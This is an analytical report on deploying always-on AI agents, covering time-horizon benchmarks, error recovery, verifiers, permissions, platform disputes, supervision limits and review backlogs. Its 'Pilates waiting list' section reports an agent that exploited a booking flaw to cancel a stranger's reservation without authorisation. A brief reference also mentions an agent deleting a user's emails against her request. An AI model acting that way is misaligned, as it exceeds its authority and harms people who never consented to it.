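Zhao's result shows that METR's curve doesn't prove agents become safer as they work, but it is much weaker evidence that they become more dangerous. The test assumes that a two-hour task carries the same risks as a one-hour task continued for another hour, and METR never tested the same task at several lengths. The paper is also a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics.

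Difficulty for AI may also not rise evenly with the time a task takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Between 2 and 30 minutes, a small change in reliability therefore shifts the estimated horizon a lot, which could account for some of the gap between the 80 and 50 percent horizons.

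The choice of formula matters a great deal to a deployer who needs very high reliability. With a T₅₀ of 4 hours 49 minutes, the half-life formula gives a 99 percent horizon of about four minutes, while setting k to 0.6 gives 15 seconds. Ord notes that METR's curve gives a 99 percent horizon 20 times longer than Hamilton's, and that the data are insufficient to determine which curve is right. Kwa, West and colleagues had too few tasks to measure even a 95 percent horizon with confidence.

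### Recovering from mistakes

The simple formulas treat every mistake as final. In practice, an agent can run its code, read the error message and try again. If each step goes wrong with probability e, and the agent repairs a share r of its mistakes before they do harm, the reliability of a step becomes

p = 1 − e × (1 − r)

If an agent makes mistakes in 5 percent of steps but repairs four out of five of them, the probability p that a step ends correctly is 99 percent, and the chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36 to 82 percent. An agent that recovers better can therefore complete longer runs even if it makes mistakes just as often.

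Recovery also makes steps depend on one another. Whether step 12 succeeds may depend on whether the agent noticed at step 9 that it had opened the wrong file. If it didn't, each further step builds on the mistake and the risk grows. Kwa, West and colleagues read 31 failed runs by an older version of GPT-4 and 32 by a newer model. The newer model adapted to its mistakes much more often instead of repeating an action that had failed. Agents still struggled in settings where no clear feedback alerted them to a mistake.

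Very few of METR's tasks punish an error, which METR itself lists as a difference from real work, as Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph*. An agent can usually overwrite a faulty program and start again, but it can't take back an email it has sent to a customer. Horizons measured on such tasks probably overstate how long the same agent could work in a live inbox before doing damage.

### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

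METR warns that its task suite cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model completes and harder ones it fails. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had few tasks left to set an upper bound.

There are also fewer long tasks, and METR has often had to guess how long a person would need for them. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives these reasons in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* for not taking its estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 literally. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The move to a larger task suite is less likely to be a problem, since METR (2026) reported that the new estimates for most of the 14 models it reassessed stayed within their earlier intervals.

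On November 20, 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

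### Evidence from longer and messier work

Results from inside AI companies are closer to ordinary use. The November 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* covers agents' work on research tasks at the company. Between March and October, their estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks that would take four to eight. Failure rates can therefore go out of date within months.

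The same figures also fit the half-life formula poorly. If 46 percent is taken as the success rate for a three-hour task, the formula predicts 21 percent at six hours, well below the 35 percent that OpenAI reports. Varying difficulty is a likely reason, because agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks monitoring a training run but only 25 percent of tasks writing code to serve models. A deployer would learn more from the success rate on its own kind of job than from a single time horizon.

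Agents can complete only very short tasks at higher reliability. Naam calculates 80 percent horizons of about 9 minutes from Google's data and 16 minutes from OpenAI's, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He estimates that projections from METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times too long. Part of this gap arises because METR times programmers with general skills, while a specialist who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four, so Naam's broader point about messy work is fairly convincing.

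METR has also tested agents on a problem with no fixed end, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. By March 2026 the volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR had six AI models continue from that point, each with up to $10,000 per run for computing and operating costs.

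GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but careful checking showed only random noise. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements of about 1 and 1.5 percent. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that people spend about $2,500 for each percent of improvement. An agent that mistakes noise for progress gets no error message and may keep building on a change that never worked.

Work that lasts for weeks depends even more on memory and recovery, because the agent's earlier actions affect what it has to do later. Zhu and Cai reviewed the literature up to August 31, 2026, including studies of persistent simulated worlds and automated laboratories. They concluded that the laboratories had shown what is feasible within narrow bounds, but had not established that agents are reliable when left alone in an open setting. Much of the evidence on recovery came from environments that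 researchers could reset.

### What safeguards can miss

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the work that an agent or a person can return to. Checkpoints suit software, where version control stores every change. Returning to one cannot reverse a payment or unsend an email, and a checkpoint saved after an unnoticed mistake contains that mistake. The copy also needs to include the user's instructions, because restoring Yue's mailbox without her request to wait could have led to the same deletions again.

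Restarting with a fresh context removes confused reasoning and old summaries, but it also loses anything the agent failed to write down. How much it helps depends on how the hazard rate changes during a run, which is unresolved. If the rate rises, dividing the work among fresh sessions should reduce errors. If it stays constant, restarts make no difference, and if it falls, each new session returns to the riskiest stage.

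A restart also does little to fix mistakes the model makes every time. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that when a model attempted one of METR's tasks repeatedly, all its attempts had the same result in 83 percent of cases. If the attempts had been independent, this would have happened in about 60 percent. Because a model's attempts are correlated, two matching answers from the same model are weak evidence that either is right.

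Tests give agents the feedback they need to recover from errors, as long as someone can state in advance what a correct result looks like. They miss qualities nobody wrote a test for. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because the changes were of poor quality or broke conventions. In an office, a test could confirm that an invoice matches its purchase order but not that the order was sensible.

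A separate verifier, usually another model, can check work that has no simple test. If an agent gets 5 percent of items wrong and the verifier catches four-fifths of those errors, 1 percent of items are still wrong. The verifier will catch fewer errors if it shares the agent's blind spots, and it will approve the wrong work if it receives the same faulty summary, so it needs the user's original request and direct access to the results. Zhu and Cai recommend comparing the actual state of the system with the user's objective instead of asking the same model whether it succeeded. In Yue's case, a verifier with only the compacted history might have concluded that the agent was efficiently carrying out a request to clean up an inbox.

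Verifiers are weakest on tasks that depend most on judgment. METR's November update reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. People are still needed for such work, and finding the errors can take them a long time. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that apparently finished work at OpenAI can contain mistakes that need substantial human correction.

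## Permissions, counterparties and rules that stop an agent

Even an agent that made no mistakes would have to stop during many jobs, because other people control things it needs. It needs credentials (the passwords or keys that let it into a system), authority to commit its deployer to a purchase or payment, and a person, firm or office willing to deal with it. Many of the people who could provide these are unavailable at night.

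### Credentials and authority

A credential determines what a system will let the agent do, while authority is what the deployer has agreed it may do. The two often differ. If the wholesaler's clerk gives the agent her own login, it can do everything she can, which may include changing a supplier's bank details. The system also records the agent's actions under her name. The agent may get stuck at night if logging in requires a confirmation code sent to her phone.

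A separate account for the agent solves most of this. The wholesaler can give that account narrower rights, tell the agent's entries apart from the clerk's, and close the account without locking her out. The account's rights still have to match what the agent is authorised to do. If company policy lets the agent spend up to £5,000 but the purchasing system accepts any amount, the limit depends entirely on the agent's instructions, which compaction can remove.

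### One order and its gates

Suppose the agent detects at 3 a.m. that a cleaning chemical is running low. It finds a new supplier abroad and prepares an £18,000 order, which needs an import permit. The waits below are invented.

| Gate | Can the agent pass it at 3 a.m.? | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the purchasing system | Yes, with its own account | None |
| £5,000 spending limit | No, a manager has to approve the order | 6 hours |
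| Signature on the supplier's contract | No, the same manager signs it | Included above |
| Supplier's reply | No, because this supplier's sales staff answer by email | 24 hours |
| Regulator's import form | It can submit the form, but an official decides | 40 hours |

If the agent passes the gates one after another, the whole job takes

elapsed time = A / s + G

where A is the agent's own working time, s is how many times faster it becomes, and G is the time spent waiting at gates. With two hours of work and 70 hours of waiting, the order takes 72 hours. An agent ten times as fast would take 70.2 hours, only 2.5 percent less, and even an instant one would take 70. Computer scientists know this relationship as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who applied it to programs that only partly benefit from faster hardware.

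The actual saving could be even smaller, because if the manager arrives at nine, an agent that finishes the paperwork earlier waits longer for her. Rearranging the gates saves much more time. If the import form doesn't depend on the supplier's answer, the agent can submit it while the supplier is deciding, which cuts the total to 48 hours.

Speed matters more for jobs with few gates, such as the 1:07 invoice run, where the clerk had approved matching entries in advance. A faster agent could also prepare more orders each night, though the manager would then have more to approve in the morning.

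### Platforms that refuse agents

A deployer can remove its own limits on an agent, but it can't make a counterparty accept the agent. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company, is the main test so far of whether a platform can use the law to keep agents out. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an agent, the Assistant, that can log into a user's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that this broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

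Amazon had a helpful precedent in a 2016 ruling by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that Facebook could revoke another company's access even though users had shared their passwords with that company (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). In March 2026 a district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. The injunction never took effect because the courts suspended it during the appeal, according to Ballard Spahr (2026).

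On August 4 the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes the court's reasoning. The Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for navigating the site. Because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, the judges held that the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon. In the Facebook case, by contrast, the other company's own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook.

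That reasoning may not protect many always-on agents. The judges left open whether the result would differ for agents that act more autonomously or whose developer's servers contact the website directly. An agent that shops from its developer's servers while the user's laptop is closed could differ from the Assistant in both ways. The ruling also addressed only Amazon's likelihood of success under the anti-hacking laws, so Amazon could still bring other claims, such as breach of contract.

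The ruling also does not require Amazon to serve agents. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, on September 20. Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that Muse keeps such details in secure storage and cannot see passwords. Amazon also complained that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages, which suggests it has a commercial interest in excluding them as well as a security concern.

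Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on September 21. Eslinger (2026) reports in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that the judge dismissed part of it on December 1 but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. No court has yet made a final ruling on whether Perplexity's agent may shop on Amazon.

### Open-source projects and customers

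Maintainers of open-source software, which anyone may read and propose changes to, mostly set conditions for AI-written work rather than ban it. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) examined the 2,000 most popular repositories on GitHub and 36 other projects and organisations, and found 281 AI policies. About 67 percent of them require a high level of human involvement, and 43 percent make the human contributor accountable. Banning fully autonomous agents is one of the most common measures against low-quality AI submissions.

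*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), an earlier study of 118 policies, found that 78 percent allowed AI-assisted contributions and 22 percent discouraged them. The Linux kernel accepts them, but contributors must disclose their use of AI and remain responsible for any bugs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Reddit’s r/opensource bans AI-made and AI-focused projects, also bans non-English speakers*. On November 11, 2026, Open Source Says No, a catalogue of AI policies, listed 22 projects with outright bans, including the web engine Servo.

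Projects often adopt these bans more to avoid extra review work than because they object to AI. COSMIC, a Linux desktop project, stopped accepting AI-generated pull requests because they created extra work for its team, and many were unplanned and rarely accepted, according to Linuxiac's *COSMIC Stops Accepting LLM-Generated Content in Pull Requests*. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes two projects, Flue and tldraw, that refuse all outside pull requests while their maintainers use agents of their own. Unlike with their own agents, those maintainers can't control how much work strangers' agents send.

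Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people in 31 countries who had experience of code review. Respondents did not treat AI authorship alone as a reason to reject a change. They wanted a limited scope, evidence that the change worked, and an identifiable person who would answer questions and maintain the code after it was merged. These are stated preferences, and reviewers may behave differently when their queue is long. An agent that submits a change at night can meet the first two conditions by itself, but the third requires its owner to follow up.

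Customers and suppliers can also refuse to deal with an agent. If a customer asks a support agent for a person at 3 a.m. and nobody is on duty, the agent can record the problem and pass it on, but the case waits until morning. A supplier has good reason not to confirm its bank details to an automated caller, since a fraudster could run the same kind of agent.

### The Pilates waiting list

Refusals like these slow agents down, but they also protect people the agent isn't working for. In an Australian case from April 2026, a gym's booking system lacked that protection. Andrew Bird of Melbourne used OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6 to book Pilates classes, according to a1.ro's *Un agent AI a spart sistemul unei săli de sport*, which relays a BBC report. The agent first found that it could book months further ahead than the gym's rules allowed.

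Bird was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether he could move up. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, so it tried cancelling the one at the top of the list, and succeeded. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* quotes its message telling Bird he had moved from fourth to third. When he asked it to put the other person back, it replied that it couldn't.

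Later accounts differ on the details. A column in The Irish Times refers to several people losing their places, and IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* puts Bird in first place afterwards. The agent's message, which describes one removal and a gain of one place, is better evidence because both articles are second-hand.

The stranger lost much more than Bird gained. On a list of ten, everyone behind the person removed would move up one place, while that person would rejoin in tenth place and miss the next free spot in the class. IBTimes UK found no sign that anyone had told the stranger why their booking had disappeared. The stranger had no say in what the agent was allowed to do and could not have stopped it.

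Bird hadn't asked for the removal, and he had the agent write to the software supplier about the flaw. A receptionist would probably have refused to cancel another member's booking, even without a written rule against it. The booking software had no equivalent check, so the agent was able to do something that neither Bird nor the gym had authorised.

### Decisions the law reserves for people

Some laws require a person to be involved even when both sides would accept an agent. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Companies have no such right, so Article 22 would not apply to the wholesaler's order from another firm.

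The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. An insurer relying on the contract exception could let its agent reject a claim at 3 a.m., but would need someone available later to reconsider it.

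A final human review doesn't always take a decision outside Article 22. European data protection authorities say the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an automated credit score can itself count as a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, an agent's recommendation to reject a claim could fall under Article 22 if staff nearly always follow its advice.

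Professional rules are often stricter about who must act. In Britain, a pharmacist can normally supply a prescription-only medicine only on a prescription from a doctor or another authorised practitioner. In US federal courts, a lawyer must sign each filing, or the party must if they have no lawyer. The chief executive and finance chief of a company listed in the US must personally certify its annual and quarterly reports. An agent can prepare these documents overnight, but each has to wait for the required person to issue, sign or certify it.

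The EU's AI Act adds oversight duties for some systems, but agents do not automatically fall into the Act's high-risk category, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026).

### When a gate is worth the delay

For a deployer's own approval gates, the benefit of each check is roughly

expected saving = p × r × L

where p is the chance that the agent's action is wrong, r the share of wrong actions that the approver catches, and L the loss from a wrong action. If 1 percent of orders are wrong, the manager catches half of those, and a wrong order loses its full value, checking the £18,000 order saves £90 on average. Checking a £200 order saves £1, probably less than a few minutes of the manager's time. A deployer could reasonably let the agent place small orders alone, especially if it can cancel them the next day.

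The case for loosening a gate is also strong when it checks the wrong thing. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, argues that restricting outside contributors reduces the number of poor submissions but does little about trust. In two major incidents, the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, attackers released malicious code through developer accounts that projects already trusted, so excluding outsiders would not have stopped them.

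Limits on agents can also restrict people's choices. The Ninth Circuit said in the Perplexity case that an injunction would harm consumer choice, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Britain relaxed its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows most significant automated decisions as long as people can challenge them and obtain human intervention. The Act keeps tighter limits for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

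But a deployer that uses the formula may count only its own losses. Removing a stranger from the waiting list did Bird no harm, so L was zero for him and no approval step would have seemed worthwhile. The argument for keeping gates is therefore strongest where a mistake would harm someone outside the arrangement or could not be undone. A required signature also gives a named professional a reason to read the document before it takes effect. How much safety that adds depends on r, which can be low if the person approves everything without reading it.

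Some checks can protect outsiders without making anyone wait. If the gym's software had verified that a cancellation came from the member who made the booking, it would have refused the agent's request immediately, at any hour.

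## How many agents one person can supervise

Every approval, question and finished item takes some of a person's time, and this limits how many agents that person can direct. Robotics researchers faced the same problem when they wanted one operator to control several robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from the neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably before it needs a person. They compare it with the interaction time, which is how long the person then spends on the robot. Applied to agents, their formula is

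number of agents = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The maximum number of agents one person can supervise is the time an agent can work alone divided by the attention it then needs, plus one for the agent the person is attending to while the others run. Suppose an agent can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention. One person can supervise five such agents, getting back to the first just as it needs help again. If the person must also spend 10 minutes checking each result, each agent needs 15 minutes of attention and the limit falls to 2.3, or about two agents.

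Longer runs raise the limit less than the formula suggests, because they usually leave more to check. Suppose checking takes half as long as the run. An agent that works alone for 40 minutes then needs 20 minutes of checking plus the original 5 minutes of attention, and the limit is only 2.6 agents. However long the runs, the limit stays below three. Olsen and Goodrich make a similar point about instructions. A robot that accepted commands in formal logic might work alone for a long time, but writing the commands could take the operator more time than the robot saved.

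Neglect time also depends on the person. Users who don't trust a robot step in sooner, so a cautious supervisor will manage fewer agents than a trusting one, even when the agents are equally capable.

### Waiting and switching

The formula assumes that agents need help one after another, at evenly spaced times. In practice, two may need it at once, and one has to wait. The table below shows the effect of this waiting, using a standard queueing model in which the 20 and 5 minutes are averages and the actual times vary at random, following an exponential distribution.

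| Agents | Working unattended, on average | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 20% | none |
| 3 | 2.2 | 55% | 2 min |
| 5 | 3.2 | 80% | 6 min |
| 8 | 3.9 | 97% | 16 min |

Going from five agents to eight adds less than one working agent, because the extra agents spend most of their time in the queue. The person would also struggle well before reaching eight. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed much worse when they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. In this model, four agents would keep a person busy 69 percent of the time. With the extra 10 minutes of checking, two agents would take up 72 percent.

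Cummings and Mitchell add the waiting time to the formula:

number of agents = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With the six-minute wait from the table, the limit falls from five agents to 2.8. In a simulation in which each operator supervised four military drones, accounting for waiting times lowered the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67 percent. Most of the waiting arose because operators hadn't noticed that a drone needed them. The prediction still fell by 36 percent in a highly automated version in which operators mainly handled exceptions.

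Office agents can wait unnoticed in the same way, for example when a clerk reads the "Succeeded" status of a scheduled task but not its transcript.

Switching between agents takes time too, because the supervisor has to remember what each one was doing. If getting back into a task takes 3 minutes, the interaction time rises from 5 to 8 minutes and the limit falls from 5 agents to 3.5. Olsen and Goodrich expect the effort of switching to grow with the number of robots, since a person can keep only a few things in working memory.

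The formula gives an upper limit rather than a forecast. It treats the agents as identical and independent, but two coding agents that edit the same file create extra work for whoever has to reconcile their changes. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports that its newer model is more accurate than the common models based on neglect time.

A deployer could also measure the number directly. Olsen and Goodrich suggest giving a person more robots than they can handle and counting how many are working acceptably at any time. If an average of three agents were working acceptably and each ran alone for 20 minutes, the formula would imply an interaction time of 10 minutes, including thinking time that no log records. The OpenAI study of Codex counted how many agents people run at once, but that count alone doesn't show how closely people supervise the agents.

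### When agents work through the night

An always-on agent also produces work while nobody is there to check it. Suppose agents produce *a* items an hour around the clock, and people review *r* items an hour for *h* hours a day. Each day the backlog changes by

change in backlog = 24 × a − r × h

and it grows without end unless

a ≤ r × h / 24

A team that reviews 6 items an hour for 10 hours a day gets through 60 items a day, so it can keep up with agents that run 24 hours a day only if they produce no more than 2.5 items an hour in total. At 4 an hour, the agents would produce 96 items a day and the backlog would grow by 36 a day. After 30 days, 1,080 items would be waiting, and the team would need 18 days to clear them even if the agents stopped. If the team doesn't work at weekends, the limit falls to about 1.8 an hour.

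A reviewer who spends 10 minutes on each item, as in the earlier example, can check six an hour. During the day, that person could supervise about two agents that each finish an item every 20 minutes. But one such agent running day and night would produce 72 items a day, more than the 60 that a single reviewer could check in a ten-hour day.

Rework lowers the limit further. If reviewers send back a fifth of submissions and the agents resubmit them, every five reviews complete only four items, and the agents can produce only 2 new items an hour. The review rate may also drop during a ten-hour day as reviewers tire.

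Even a stable backlog causes delays. With items arriving at exactly 2.5 an hour, the team would find 35 waiting after each 14-hour night. If it reviewed the oldest first, the last of these would wait almost six more hours.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The firm set no limits on spending for AI tools. By the end of the study period, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

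AI was probably not the only cause of this increase. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they began using AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. They estimated that AI multiplied output by about 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI, and because two stricter methods gave smaller average effects that were not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

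Whatever the cause, the reviewers had to deal with the whole increase. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The company relied increasingly on automated review:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

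Because the total also tripled, these shares imply that about nine times as many pull requests went without any human review. The number that received a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, so careful review grew only slightly faster than the number of reviewers, much as the backlog formula predicts. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without a comment.

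The company avoided an endless queue by letting more changes skip careful review. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received human review comments took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The figure for all pull requests recovered sooner because fewer of them went through this kind of review.

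AI-written changes may also take longer to review. At this company, they took about 20 percent longer from the first human review to merging than the same author's other changes of similar size, although they went through no more rounds of revision. Rahman and colleagues, however, cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which Zhong and colleagues found 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-generated code. If each review took 11.8 percent longer, the limit in the example would fall from 2.5 to 2.2 items an hour.

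In open-source projects, human review of agents' work may be increasing. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that in mid-2025 more than half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards 14 percent, the usual level for human-written ones. However, in 40.1 percent of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5 percent. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than human work depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer.

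The study by He and colleagues mostly covered tools that developers ran themselves, so it doesn't test agents that work all night. Such agents could widen the gap between writing and reviewing code, since they would keep producing code while developers are away.

### From code to releases

Review is one of several human steps between writing code and releasing a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to see how much of the extra code written with AI tools got through these steps. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Among developers who used everything from autocompletion to autonomous agents, commits (saved sets of code changes) rose by 180 percent, the number of projects they worked on by 50 percent, and releases by only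 30 percent.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human work that AI hadn't speeded up. In their model, each stage of production combines output from the stage before with new effort. If the earlier stage produces A times as much and the effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output is multiplied by

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Here θ is how strongly the stage depends on the earlier output, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The observed figures fit a σ of 0.25, so extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. If θ were one half, 2.8 times as much code would raise the next stage's output by 24 percent, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26 percent.

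The model probably overstates the need for review, because it assumes that AI output is useless until a person has checked it. The company that He and colleagues studied let many changes through without human review. Developers may also have used agents for experiments they never meant to release, which would explain part of the gap between commits and releases. The 30 percent estimate doesn't depend on the model, but it comes from public GitHub activity and may not apply to software companies build for internal use.

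### Signs of lower quality

In the study by He and colleagues, the share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly across the company. That share would probably have risen if overloaded reviewers were letting many more faulty changes through. Developers also opened hardly any extra bug fixes after merging AI-written changes, once the comparison allowed for how busy they were.

The merge rate changed more, falling from 91 to 85 percent. He and colleagues call this essentially flat, but there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, so about five times as many were never merged. AI-written changes did not clearly cause the drop, because they merged at about the same rate as other changes by the same author in the same month.

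*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) also found little sign of a drop in quality. The study compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people, all from popular open-source Python projects. The agents' changes introduced bugs about as often as people's changes, or less often, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

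These results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence against slow damage. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues tested only merged changes, so the projects had already rejected the worst changes. Counts of reversals and quick fixes also include only the errors that someone has noticed. If people read less of the code, some faults may take longer to appear in these figures.

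Rejected work still takes up reviewers' time. In the data that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues collected, projects merged 90 percent of the pull requests from OpenAI's Codex but 38 percent of those from Devin, another coding agent. At those rates, a project receives 1.1 pull requests from Codex for each one it merges, compared with 2.6 from Devin. The two agents worked on different projects and tasks, so the gap doesn't show that Codex is better.

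### Ways to keep up

The simplest response to a growing backlog is to review only a sample. Of the 96 items a day in the earlier example, the team could check 60 and let the other 36 through. If 5 percent contained errors, about two faulty items a day would go through unchecked. If the sample is random, the team can estimate how often the agents make mistakes, but the errors in unchecked items remain.

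A deployer can reduce the harm by deciding what to check based on how much damage an error could do. The wholesaler might check every change of bank details but only one in five invoices that match their purchase orders. A paper by He and colleagues recommends that companies decide in advance which changes can skip human review and keep track of the code that people no longer read.

Grouping related items saves time because the reviewer works out their shared context only once. If that takes 4 of the 10 minutes per item, reviewing five related items together takes 34 minutes instead of 50. The limit then rises from 2.5 to 3.7 items an hour, which is still below the 4 that the agents produce. The items have to be related, as five invoices from one supplier are. Combining five unrelated code changes in one pull request would make it harder to review.

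Agents can take over some of the reviewing. If they settled half of the items without a person, the limit would double to 5 an hour. Few studies have tested how well this works. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compared 281 pull requests that had comments only from review agents with 1,176 that had comments only from people. Projects merged 45 percent of the first group and 68 percent of the second, and closed 35 percent and 22 percent without merging. The rest were still open.

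This doesn't prove that human review improved the changes. Maintainers may have ignored the weakest ones and left only the agents to comment on them. Chowdhury and colleagues also found that most of the closed pull requests in the agent-only group had few useful comments, but they didn't check the merged ones, so we can't tell from their results whether poor comments caused the failures.

Agents that can comment on a change but not approve it may even add to the work, because someone has to sort through their comments. Chowdhury and colleagues cite an earlier study in which developers acted on 60 percent of human comments but only 0.9 to 19.2 percent of agents' comments, depending on the tool. They recommend using review agents for narrow checks, such as security and code style, and keeping human approval for merging. If a deployer follows this advice, the changes people review will be better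 prepared, but people will still have to look at each one.

The remaining option is for agents to produce less. Some reviewers in Rahman and colleagues' survey wanted controls on how much AI-written work could enter the queue. A deployer can stop agents from starting new items once a set number are waiting. At 4 items an hour, agents would fill the team's daily capacity of 60 in 15 hours and could stay idle for the other nine. If every item needs human review, the idle time doesn't reduce the amount of finished work. It would save about $48 a day for each agent at $5.28 an hour, the cost of the earlier example on Claude Opus 5.5.

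Review time does not limit how many agents one person can supervise if the agents' work rarely needs review. An agent that watches a server and reports only faults can run all night without adding much to the review queue, because it leaves nothing to check unless it finds a fault.

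## What happens to working hours, strain and job content

A person's hours, attention and tasks can all change once agents become part of the job, but the supervision formulas treat hours and attention as fixed.

### More tasks and fewer pauses

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, observed these changes at a US technology company of about 200 people that did not require staff to use AI. Their study ran from April to December 2025, and they published early findings in the Harvard Business Review. Ye regularly watched people work and attended meetings at the company. The researchers also held about 40 interviews with staff in engineering, product, design, research and operations, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *In the workforce, AI is having the opposite effect* (2026).

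In an interview with Laura Counts of Berkeley's Haas School of Business, Ye said that people's jobs broadened as they took on tasks they would once have left to a colleague or not attempted. They also sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so work filled time that used to be a break. Many kept several tasks going at once, reviewing code or sitting in a meeting while AI worked in the background.

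While working this way, employees described a sense of momentum and said they could do more. Looking back over a longer period, some said they felt busier and less able to disconnect. Ye thinks this can become a cycle in which extra output becomes the expected standard and people stretch further to exceed it. Willison (2026), in *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, recognised the pattern from his own programming. He often runs two or three projects in parallel, and after an hour or two his mental energy for the day is almost gone.

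The Berkeley study shows how work can spread, but not how often it does or by how many hours. It covered one firm where people chose to use AI. It had no comparison group, so a new product or a tight deadline could also have made the staff busier that year. The study also didn't separate always-on agents from other AI tools. People don't have to prompt a scheduled agent at lunchtime, which could leave their breaks free. But the agent can also finish a job or send a question at any hour, so there may always be something new to check.

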